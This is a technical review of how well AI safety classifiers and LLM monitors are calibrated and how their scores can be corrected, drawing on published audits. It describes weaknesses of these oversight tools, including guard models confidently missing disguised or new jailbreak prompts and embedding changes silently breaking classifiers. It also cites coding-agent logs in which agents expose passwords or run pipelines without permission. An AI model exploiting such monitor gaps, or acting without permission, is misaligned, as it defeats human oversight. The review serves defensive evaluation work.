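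Class-conditional ECE can be high even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 100 texts a score of 0.8, and exactly 80 of them are unsafe. It is perfectly calibrated on these texts. But on the 80 unsafe texts, its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 100%, a gap of 20 points. On the 20 safe texts, its accuracy is 0%, a gap of 80 points. Only a classifier that is always right and fully confident gets zero on both classes. A high value is therefore a sign of confident mistakes in one class, but an operator should not adjust the scores just to reduce it.

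Errors can also cancel between groups of texts. If a classifier's scores are 10 points too high in English and 10 points too low in Chinese, a bin with equal numbers of both shows no error. The oral cancer study computes calibration for each held-out group of images and then averages the results, because pooling the images would let errors in opposite directions cancel. An operator can likewise compute calibration separately for each language, product or category of harm, though each group needs enough texts to keep the upward bias small.

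### Calibrated to the judge

All these measures compare the scores with labels, and in practice the labels often come from a judge. A score can match the judge's labels perfectly and still be wrong about how many texts are unsafe. Suppose that the judge flags 90% of unsafe texts and 5% of safe ones. Among texts that are truly unsafe with probability t, the share that the judge flags is

s = 0.90 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

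A classifier that is calibrated to the judge gives these texts the score s. To get the true probability, the operator solves for t:

t = (s − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

A score of 0.10 then means a true probability of 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.06. The table converts a few other scores.

| Score calibrated to the judge | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 |
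| 0.90 | 1 |

Low scores overstate the risk because most of the judge's flags on low-scoring texts are false alarms. High scores understate it because the judge misses some unsafe texts. For scores below 0.05 or above 0.90, the formula gives impossible probabilities, a sign that the error rates are wrong for those texts.

The difference is largest when an operator adds up scores to count unsafe outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, the judge flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Scores calibrated to this judge add up to 585, nearly six times the true number.

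The conversion assumes that the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same at every score, but these rates often vary. Judges probably make more mistakes on borderline texts than on obvious ones, and a classifier that has learned a judge's systematic errors gives high scores to the safe texts that the judge tends to flag. At a score of 0.10, for example, the true probability that a text is unsafe could be zero if the judge flags 10% of the safe texts with that score instead of 5%, and is about 0.09 if it flags only 2%.

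Small errors in the judge's measured error rates also matter a lot when unsafe texts are rare. If the judge in the last example really flags 4% of safe texts and the operator still enters 5% in the formula, the result is a negative number of unsafe outputs. It is safer to have people label a sample from each range of scores and compare the scores with those labels. This takes more human labels, but it doesn't depend on the judge's errors being the same everywhere.

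### Calibrating a threshold

Papers on moderation also use the word "calibrate" for choosing a threshold so that the classifier flags a chosen share of texts, such as the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. This sets how often the classifier flags a text, but it doesn't turn the scores into probabilities. If the threshold is 0.62, that number is only a position in the ranking, and 5% or 95% of the texts with that score could be unsafe.

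Even a perfectly calibrated classifier flags more texts than a small review team can handle if the threshold is too low. When a paper calls a classifier calibrated, readers should check whether it compares scores with observed frequencies or reports only a flag rate.

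## How well calibrated are these classifiers, and can their probabilities be corrected?

Most guard models in published tests are overconfident, meaning they are wrong more often than their probabilities imply. An operator can correct the probabilities with a simple formula, but this works well only if the labelled texts used to fit the formula resemble the live traffic. Logistic regression has a calibration advantage in theory, but hardly anyone seems to have measured this advantage on chatbot output.

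### The first broad audit

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard models' calibration, testing nine models on twelve data sets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%. MD-Judge, which only classifies responses, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The other models averaged between 16.1% and 28.5% on prompts and between 17.8% and 28.0% on responses. All of these averages exceed 10%, which the researchers treat as the limit for acceptable calibration.

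Most of the models were overconfident, except MD-Judge and two Aegis guard models from NVIDIA. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. On the answers in WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 missed 35.6% of the unsafe ones (about 100) and flagged 3.5% of the safe ones (about 50), so most of its mistakes were unsafe answers that it labeled safe.

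Some exact figures are hard to reconcile. If a classifier is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%. Yet Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 32.3% on BeaverTails, where its published miss and false-alarm rates imply an error rate of 27.2%. Either many of its less confident verdicts were right more often than its confidence implied, or the two results come from different set-ups.

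ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the answer. When the requests were harmful but disguised, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, an older open chatbot. The 28-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 answers, and small samples inflate ECE. For example, MD-Judge's ECE was at least 14.4% for each of the ten chatbots but only 12.9% on the full set.

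On that full set, WildGuard's ECE was 34.9% for prompts and 13.1% for responses. Disguising a request changes the prompt a great deal but may change the answer much less, which would help operators who screen output.

A low ECE can also mean that the test was easy. On GPT-4's answers to attack prompts, all nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0%, because GPT-4 clearly refused them. An operator whose chatbot rarely gives harmful answers could see a similarly low figure and learn little about how the guard model scores those answers.

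### Scoring a blank answer

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the user's prompt affects the verdict on a response. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank answer is harmless, so the unsafe score should be close to zero whatever the prompt. The table shows the average scores.

| Guard model | Blank answer to a safe prompt | Blank answer to an unsafe prompt |
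|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 38% | 71% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 37% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 84% |

The scores evidently depended largely on the prompt, although the models were instructed to classify the response. A blank answer is unusual, and a clear refusal might have lowered the scores more. The test covered only Llama Guard models.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of how much the prompt affects verdicts on responses. The verdict changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces. It also found that models with separate templates for prompts and responses largely avoid the problem. But Llama Guard also has separate instructions, and the blank-answer test suggests that these are not always enough.

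### Guard models and general-purpose models on the same items

Liu and colleagues tested only guard models. Hu compared four guard models with six general-purpose LLMs on the same items from his balanced benchmark. He left out about 200 items on everyday moral judgments, which guard models are not meant to cover.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
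| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had training data that overlapped with one test set. Excluding those sets, the four guard models' ECE averaged 13%, still below the general-purpose models' 20.5%. Better calibration did not mean fewer misses. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

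A low ECE doesn't mean that a model classifies accurately. Over all 1,400 items, the two lowest ECEs belonged to two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B (12.6%) and OLMo-2-7B (12.7%), but Qwen was right on 86% of the items and OLMo on 68%. Qwen missed 9% of the harmful items and OLMo missed 54%. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 99% for Qwen and 80% for OLMo.

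Hu also asked the general-purpose models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 8.6% with stated confidence and 19.5% with token probabilities. However, token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. Stated confidence is still useful when a service hides token probabilities, as OpenAI's does for GPT-5.4 mini.

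### Newer guard models

The guard models in both audits date from 2023 and 2024. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and then trained it further to improve its calibration. The table shows its ECE before and after the further training.

| Text | Test set | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
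| Chatbot answers | BeaverTails | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Chatbot answers | Aegis 2.0 | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Chatbot answers | WildGuardMix | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Chatbot answers | SafeRLHF | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Logs of AI agents using tools | ATBench | 49.2% | 7.9% |
| Text judged under a supplied policy | PolicyGuardBench | 41.4% | 10.0% |
| Text judged under a supplied policy | DynaBench | 39.5% | 5.9% |

Qwen3Guard was already better calibrated than most of the older models on ordinary chatbot answers, but on unfamiliar formats it gave high probabilities to wrong labels. Its F1 on the agent logs was only 9.8%, so it must have missed nearly all of the unsafe ones. A low ECE on chatbot answers is therefore not a reason to trust the same model's probabilities on agent logs.

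For the further training, Pham and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in other formats, such as a conversation or an agent log. They penalised the model when its confidence in one version exceeded the average probability it gave to the right label in the other versions. They penalised underconfidence less, because an underconfident verdict usually only leads to an extra review.

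Lek and colleagues report a much higher average ECE for Qwen3Guard, 13.8%, against 8.8% for their own model. Their test sets overlap only partly with those of Pham and colleagues, and the two teams may have handled Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict differently. Lek and colleagues probably counted controversial texts as unsafe, because their F1 of 69.0 for the 4-billion-parameter version on ToxicChat is close to the 69.5 that the Qwen team reported for strict mode. Qwen3Guard's calibration may therefore depend on the mode the operator chooses. In both studies, the researchers' own model was the best calibrated.

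Calibration also differs among older model families. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that IBM's Granite Guardian models started out relatively well calibrated on BeaverTails. Training meant to make verdicts less sensitive to wording cut the ECE of the Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of at least 23%.

### Why logistic regression often starts out better calibrated

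Logistic regression has an advantage because of the way the software fits it. Fitting stops when the weight changes, which are proportional to (y − p) × z, add up to zero over the training texts. The bias behaves like a weight whose z is always 1. Without a penalty or class weights, the fitted classifier therefore satisfies

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

In other words, its scores on the training texts add up to the number of unsafe texts among them. If 400 of 20,000 texts are unsafe, the scores add up to 400 and average 0.02.

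The same holds for every dimension of the embedding: Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × zᵢ = 0. If one dimension were 1 for Chinese texts and 0 for all others, the average score of the Chinese training texts would equal the share of them that is unsafe. Real dimensions rarely correspond to a single property, but the equations still rule out any error on the training data that different weights could have removed.

These equations concern averages, so the scores can still be too high in one range and too low in another. They also apply only to the training data. An unpenalised classifier with too few training texts can satisfy them by giving each of those texts a score near 0 or 1, and it will then be badly overconfident on new texts.

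The L2 penalty reduces this overconfidence. It changes the equation for each weight to

(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × zᵢ = 2λw

so the scores are slightly too cautious on the training data. Most software leaves the bias out of the penalty, in which case the overall average still matches.

Class weights that give both classes equal influence have a much larger effect. They change the first equation to Σ cᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. If the 400 unsafe texts in the example score 0.80 on average, the safe ones must average 0.20 to satisfy this equation. The scores then add up to 400 × 0.80 + 19,600 × 0.20 = 4,240, more than ten times the number of unsafe texts.

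Guard models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy too, but their billions of parameters can push the score of nearly every training text close to 0 or 1, much like the unpenalised logistic regression with too few texts.

There is very little evidence for this advantage in moderation. No one seems to have published an ECE for a logistic regression on frozen embeddings that screens chatbot answers. The closest result comes from a version of Pham and colleagues' model trained without the confidence penalty. Its final layer is a linear classifier on the network's hidden states, much like a logistic regression, yet its ECE was between 25% and 38% on the three unfamiliar formats. Training also adjusted the rest of the network, so frozen embeddings might do better. But the result shows that a logistic output layer doesn't guarantee calibrated scores on unfamiliar text.

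### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction works on the logit of the score, ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides it by one number, T:

corrected p = sigmoid(ℓ / T)

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98. Dividing the logit by T = 2.7 lowers the score to sigmoid(1.48) = 0.81, and T = 9 lowers it to 0.61. A T below 1 makes the scores more extreme. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled texts that the classifier did not train on.

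Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T doesn't change their signs, so every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. It also keeps the texts in the same order, so ROC-AUC doesn't change. Any other threshold needs the same correction as the scores to flag the same texts. For example, if T is 2.7, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.69.

Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of his items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all six models were overconfident. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. Llama's fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, which is still poor. Temperature scaling can make Llama's many false alarms less confident but cannot reverse them. Hu did not apply it to the guard models.

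Liu and colleagues found much smaller improvements. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guard models, but by at most 3.3 points. It raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%, because MD-Judge was not overconfident and the scaling made its scores less extreme.

One reason for the difference is the data used for fitting. Hu's two halves came from the same seven test sets. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all their test data, including responses. This raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on the answers in WildGuardMix from 11.1% to 13.0%. Fitting the temperature on only 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data instead lowered the ECE to 8.6%.

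Pham and colleagues' test on unfamiliar formats gave a similar result. Average ECE was 30.0% without correction, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 7.9% with their training method. The comparison between the first two figures is not exact, because they probably came from different training runs. Temperature scaling can't change verdicts, yet F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 66.8 without it and 64.7 with it.

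### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one:

corrected p = sigmoid(a × ℓ + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of changing a logit z to az + b in which b is zero and a is 1/T. The shift b helps when a classifier flags too much or too little. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a logit of 1 becomes −0.5, so the score falls from 0.73 to 0.38 and, with a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". The ranking of texts by score stays the same as long as a is positive.

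The shift that Platt scaling adds can make a large difference, as *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found when LLMs labelled text for research. On a task about how calm or excited a text is, one way of reading DeepSeek-R1-7B's confidence gave an ECE of 0.819. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.391 and Platt scaling to 0.007. The published figures suggest the model's labels were right only about 11% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot lower confidence below 50%, which is still about 39 points above that accuracy.

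An ECE of 0.007 does not make those labels useful. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Brier score after Platt scaling was between 0.227 and 0.230 for all three ways of reading its confidence. This suggests that the scaling gave every text nearly the same probability, close to the model's average accuracy.

Isotonic regression replaces scores with probabilities that rise in steps, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose an operator sorts 5,000 labelled outputs by score into five equal groups, and the shares of unsafe outputs, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 2% and 15%. The third group is out of order, so the method merges it with the second and gives both 0.35%. In practice, the method starts with individual outputs instead of groups.

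Isotonic regression can correct errors of any shape, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling. If the five highest-scoring texts in the sample all happen to be unsafe, it gives every future text in that range a 100% probability of being unsafe. It never reverses the order of two texts, but it can give them the same score, so the operator can't tell which to review first.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that neither isotonic regression nor temperature scaling guarantees a particular false-alarm rate at a given threshold. An operator who needs a specific rate still has to measure it on safe texts from ordinary traffic.

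### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The operator gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities. The software then divides each text's probabilities by these and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

corrected p(unsafe) ∝ p(unsafe) / p(unsafe | blank)

corrected p(safe) ∝ p(safe) / p(safe | blank)

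A good guard model should give "safe" a high probability on a blank input, because that is the right verdict. The correction treats any preference for one verdict on a blank input as a bias, on the grounds that the input contains no evidence. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. A prompt with a score of 0.01 then gets a corrected score of 0.67.

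This explains WildGuard's strange results in Liu and colleagues' tests. Contextual calibration cut its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's prompts, which are all unsafe, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where most are safe. The correction had apparently made the model flag nearly everything. Contextual calibration also lowered the average ECE on prompts for the other five guard models, but by less than 3 percentage points.

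Batch calibration does the same with the average probabilities over a batch of real texts, again without labels. It is a poor fit for live moderation because it treats the average text as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the average score in the batch is 0.01, a text with that score gets a corrected score of 0.50.

The table shows the average ECE on responses with each method.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
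|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Aegis Defensive | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Aegis Permissive | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench Llama | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench Mistral | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
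| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

When the models classified responses, contextual calibration improved calibration for two of them and worsened it for seven. Temperature scaling is the safer choice, even when it is fitted on poorly matched data, but it never brought a model's average calibration error below 14%.

### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score is right only for the mix of safe and unsafe texts it was calibrated on. Half of Hu's items are harmful, and in the data sets Liu and colleagues used, the unsafe share ranges from 13% to 100%. Live traffic contains a far smaller share of unsafe texts, so the same score means a much lower risk there.

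The correction uses odds, p / (1 − p). If π₀ is the share of unsafe texts in the calibration data and π is the share in live traffic, then

live odds = odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose a classifier was calibrated on balanced data and 1% of live outputs are unsafe. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The second fraction is 1 for balanced data, so the live odds are 9 × 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.091, or a probability of 8.3%. The table gives other values.

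| Score from balanced data | 1% of traffic unsafe | 0.1% of traffic unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction for a 1% rate of unsafe texts subtracts 4.6 from every score on the logit scale, which is the same as lowering the bias of a logistic regression by 4.6. The texts stay in the same order, but with a threshold of 0.5, only those that originally scored above 0.99 are now classified as unsafe.

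The same formula undoes the usual class weights if the operator sets π₀ to 0.5. It also applies to LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". The conversion to a probability treats both labels as equally common, but an operator can use the real base rate instead.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of unsafe texts has changed, so safe texts in live traffic still resemble those in the calibration data. This is often false, because operators collect borderline texts for training. Suppose ordinary safe outputs score 0.90 only a twentieth as often as the safe calibration texts did. The odds that a live output with that score is unsafe are then 20 times higher than the corrected estimate, and the probability is about 65% instead of 8.3%.

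An operator can avoid this assumption by fitting Platt scaling on a random sample of live outputs with human labels. The fit then accounts for the base rate and for what ordinary safe text looks like. But this method needs a large sample, since at a base rate of 1%, 2,000 random outputs contain only about 20 unsafe ones.

### Severity scores from prompted monitors

Many operators prompt a general-purpose LLM to rate severity instead of asking for a probability. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how 16 LLMs used a scale from 1 to 10 on 2,904 logs of AI coding agents. The researchers had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions. They measured how well each LLM ranked the logs and how far its ratings were from reference ratings on average. They did not compute ECE because a severity rating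 isn't a probability.

The best monitors ranked the logs well. Claude Opus 4.8 had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, where 1 means identical order. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error among single monitors, 0.90 points. But the models used the scale differently. In one log, an agent had saved a website token that is public by design. The reference rating was 2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8. In another, an agent ran a production pipeline without permission. The reference rating was 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2 and GPT-5.5 gave 7. An alert set at 7 or above would therefore flag different logs depending on the monitor, so the operator has to set the threshold again after replacing one.

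Running the same monitor several times barely reduced the average error for most models, because each run has the same bias. Averaging ratings from different companies' models worked better. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had an average error of 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 0.82. These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same logs it used to measure them. The reference ratings also came from LLMs, though through a more elaborate process that included information about which failure had been inserted. The researchers agreed with these ratings in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

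An operator can turn such ratings into probabilities by having people label some texts at each rating. If 12 of 100 texts rated 7 are unsafe, a 7 means about a 12% chance that a text is unsafe. *ConformalGuard* notes that isotonic regression on coarse scores becomes a lookup table of this kind. With only ten possible ratings, it gives every text rated 7 the same probability.

Asking an LLM judge for more information can improve how well it ranks texts. Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied LLM ratings of text summaries at Microsoft in *SAJA*. Correcting a single overall rating with Platt scaling or isotonic regression cut the typical error from 1.46 to 0.52 points, but the rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.60. They then had the LLM rate several aspects of each summary in one call and trained a small model to combine the ratings. The rank correlation rose to 0.74 and the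 error fell to 0.42. The method typically needs 100 to 500 human labels. On a hate speech test, it reached an F1 of 0.87, the same as an earlier method that needs many LLM calls to set up for each task.

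## What happens when the model, the traffic or the policy changes?

A logistic regression keeps the same weights after training, but the operator may replace the network that computes the embeddings, users and chatbots may start to produce new kinds of text, and the company may rewrite its policy. Each of these changes can make the classifier less accurate for a different reason, and each needs a different fix.

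| What changes | Embedding of a given text | Correct label of a given text | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding network | changes | stays the same | embed the stored texts again and refit on the old labels |
| The texts | stays the same | stays the same | label examples of the new texts and refit |
| The policy | stays the same | may change | relabel the stored texts and refit |

If a separate network computes the embeddings, a new chatbot changes only the texts being screened. With an activation probe, a new chatbot also changes the activations used as input.

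### Replacing the embedding network

A classifier's weights only work with the network they were fitted to. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, a typical unsafe text has the embedding (1, 0) and a typical safe one (−1, 0), and the weights are (3, 0) with no bias. The logits are 3 and −3, so the scores are 0.95 and 0.05. If a new network stores the same information in the other dimension, the embeddings become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both logits are then 0 and both scores are 0.5. Refitting on the new embeddings with the old labels gives the weights (0, 3) and restores the original scores.

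If the new embeddings have a different number of dimensions, the software can't multiply them by the old weights and reports an error. If the number is the same, the software returns scores that look normal.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to measure how much change a classifier can tolerate. They trained logistic regressions on embeddings of news-site comments, scaled to length 1, and then disturbed the embeddings of the test comments while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. Without disturbance, ROC-AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. A disturbance of strength 0.028 reduced it to 0.4975, no better than guessing, and stronger disturbances made little further difference. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that a change of 1% to 2% in the embeddings, or a turn of about 1 degree, can break a safety classifier, and that operators must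 retrain it at every model update.

Random noise pushes logits up or down but does not pull them towards zero, which explains the result on confidence. If a logit is 2 and noise shifts it by 4 in either direction, it becomes 6 or −2. The classifier then predicts "unsafe" with 99.8% confidence or "safe" with 88% confidence.

### How large was the simulated change?

The disturbance was simulated noise, and it was much larger than the paper states. In the main version, the formula adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions. The squares add up, so the noise vector has a length of about

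0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so adding noise of length 0.60 to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.60). Noise about 30 times smaller would turn it by about 1 degree.

The results are partly reassuring because ROC-AUC fell by less than 5% at a strength of 0.01, which turns the embeddings by about 17 degrees. If the simulation followed the printed formula, the classifier tolerated a fairly large random change.

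Classifiers may fail at a noise strength of 0.02 because they standardise their input. The numbers in a unit-length embedding with 896 dimensions have a typical size of only 0.033, and they may vary between texts by much less. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 0.01 across the training texts, noise of 0.02 is twice the normal variation between texts. This explanation is likelier than the one in the appendix, which assumes a typical logit of 1 and calculates logit noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Noise of that size would reverse only about 5% of verdicts with a logit of 1, which is far from random guessing.

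The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding and mixing each embedding with a rotated copy of itself. The table shows how far each method should turn an embedding, according to the paper's formulas.

| Disturbance | Turn at strength 0.02 | Turn at strength 0.15 | Expected effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every dimension | 31° | 77° | large |
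| One fixed vector added to every embedding | 1° | 9° | almost none |
| Mixture with a rotated copy | 2° | 14° | depends on the embeddings |

All three reportedly reduced ROC-AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the greatest strength. The formula for the fixed vector can't produce this result, because adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every logit. Logits of 3, 1 and −2 might become 7, 5 and 2, so the classifier would flag all three texts but still rank them in the same order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards changes this only slightly. Accuracy could fall to 50% on a balanced test set, but ROC-AUC should hardly change. Either the simulation did something other than what the paper describes, or the reported result is wrong. This matters because an operator can correct a uniform shift by moving the threshold, without refitting any weights.

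Several other numbers in the paper conflict. In the text, ECE rises from 1.2% before the disturbance to 22.6% at the greatest strength, but in a figure it rises from 6.1% to 26.9%. According to the text, 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8. But the text also gives these confident errors as 38.4% of all test comments and all errors as 48.3%, which makes the share 80%. The paper's claim that instruction tuning makes unsafe text harder to separate from safe text rests on comparing a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one, so the difference in size could explain the result.

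The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A fixed linear classifier fails if its embeddings change enough, and its average confidence may not reveal the failure. The experiment doesn't show that a small change is enough to cause this failure, or that real updates cause changes of this kind. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real changes as unknown.

### Evidence from real model changes

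Two studies of real changes suggest that the damage varies widely. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* examined guard models after further training on entirely harmless data. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, all of its outputs became ambiguous, and the separation between harmful and harmless text in its hidden states broke down. A probe on those hidden states would have lost the pattern it relied on, and refitting the probe might not have recovered it.

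*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared 14 model configurations from four families, some with their safety training removed. Some modifications collapsed or rotated the separation between harmful and harmless text, while others left it intact. An operator therefore can't assume, without testing, that a classifier will still work after an update or that it will fail. The paper's tool for detecting modified models classified 10 of the 14 configurations correctly.

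If a classifier uses a separate embedding network, the operator usually decides when to change that network. But if another company runs the network as a service, that company might update it without notice. The operator can detect this without labels by embedding the same few texts every day and comparing the results with stored copies. Any difference beyond rounding means that the network or its settings have changed.

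### New kinds of text

The classifier can fail when the texts change, even if the embedding network and the policy stay the same. For example, a new chatbot may phrase its answers differently. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE varied by 28 points depending on which chatbot wrote the answers. New attacks and new subjects can cause larger problems.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured this with classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training). Instead of embeddings, most of their small classifiers use how often certain words or character sequences appear in a text, with more weight on those that are rare in the training data. The researchers compared the small classifiers with two language models, DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma 2 2B, that they had trained further on the same task.

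A study combined nine public collections of prompts. One test mixed all nine and split them at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same sources. Another test used four collections for training and the other five for testing.

| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Attacks missed, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, linear | 0.964 | 0.424 | 73% |
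| Word frequencies, decision trees (LightGBM) | 0.968 | 0.412 | 74% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 34% |
| Flag every prompt | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0% |

On familiar sources, LightGBM nearly matched Gemma at about a fifth of the estimated cost ($2.77 per million prompts against $13.54). On new sources, it missed almost three quarters of the attacks. F1 is a poor guide on the new sources because 97% of the test prompts are attacks (3,196 attacks and only 100 safe prompts). As the last row shows, a rule that flags everything gets a higher F1 than every classifier in the table. The miss rates are more useful, but 100 safe prompts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

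Word-frequency classifiers fail this way because a word that never appeared in training adds nothing to the score. If all the words that mark a prompt as an attack are new, the classifier counts only the ordinary words around them, and the prompt looks safe. Adding more words to the vocabulary can make this worse. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on different numbers of words and word pairs. Increasing the number from 500 to 20,000 raised its F1 on familiar sources from 0.935 to 0.962. On new sources, F1 fell from 0.392 to 0.303, probably because many of the added words were specific to the training collections.

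An embedding may handle new words better, since its network has usually been trained on text that contains them and places them near related words. The results from Majhi and colleagues show that a random split can hide a serious weakness. However, they studied prompts and did not test embeddings, so their results don't show how much the performance of a logistic regression on embedded chatbot answers would drop.

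Word-frequency classifiers did very well on disguised text in one test and badly in another. The difference is probably due to whether the training data included disguised examples.

### Confident mistakes

GuardChain is a cascade that sends a prompt from LightGBM to a small neural network called Mamba only if LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65. Its researchers report that LightGBM passed 72% of the attacks from new sources with high confidence. The cascade can't correct those mistakes because the prompts never reach Mamba.

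But the 72% (2,307 of 3,196) includes every attack that LightGBM passed, whatever its confidence. GuardChain sent at least 397 of those to Mamba, which caught them, so LightGBM can't have passed them with high confidence. It therefore passed at most 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks (60%) with high confidence.

Sending 20% of the prompts to Mamba raised F1 on new sources from 0.435 to 0.573. On familiar sources, GuardChain sent only 1.9% of prompts to Mamba and reached an F1 of 0.911, below the 0.968 that LightGBM reached alone. The cascade starts with a filter of fixed text patterns, which classifies about 18% of the familiar prompts and probably caused most of this loss.

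Mamba alone reached an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources, and the researchers conclude that it recognises the intent behind unfamiliar attacks. That conclusion is doubtful, because Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 safe prompts, so it was close to flagging everything. The sources were also probably not new to it. The researchers used one trained version of Mamba for all their tests, and its training on jailbreaks apparently drew on all nine collections.

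Having seen the prompts before makes a large difference on this test set. When the researchers trained Gemma on the random split of all nine collections, its F1 on the five that were meant to be new rose from 0.795 to 0.997. The random split puts 70% of all prompts in the training set, so Gemma had probably trained on most of the test prompts. In another experiment in the paper, LightGBM scored 0.991 on the same prompts, most likely for the same reason.

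### Changing the policy

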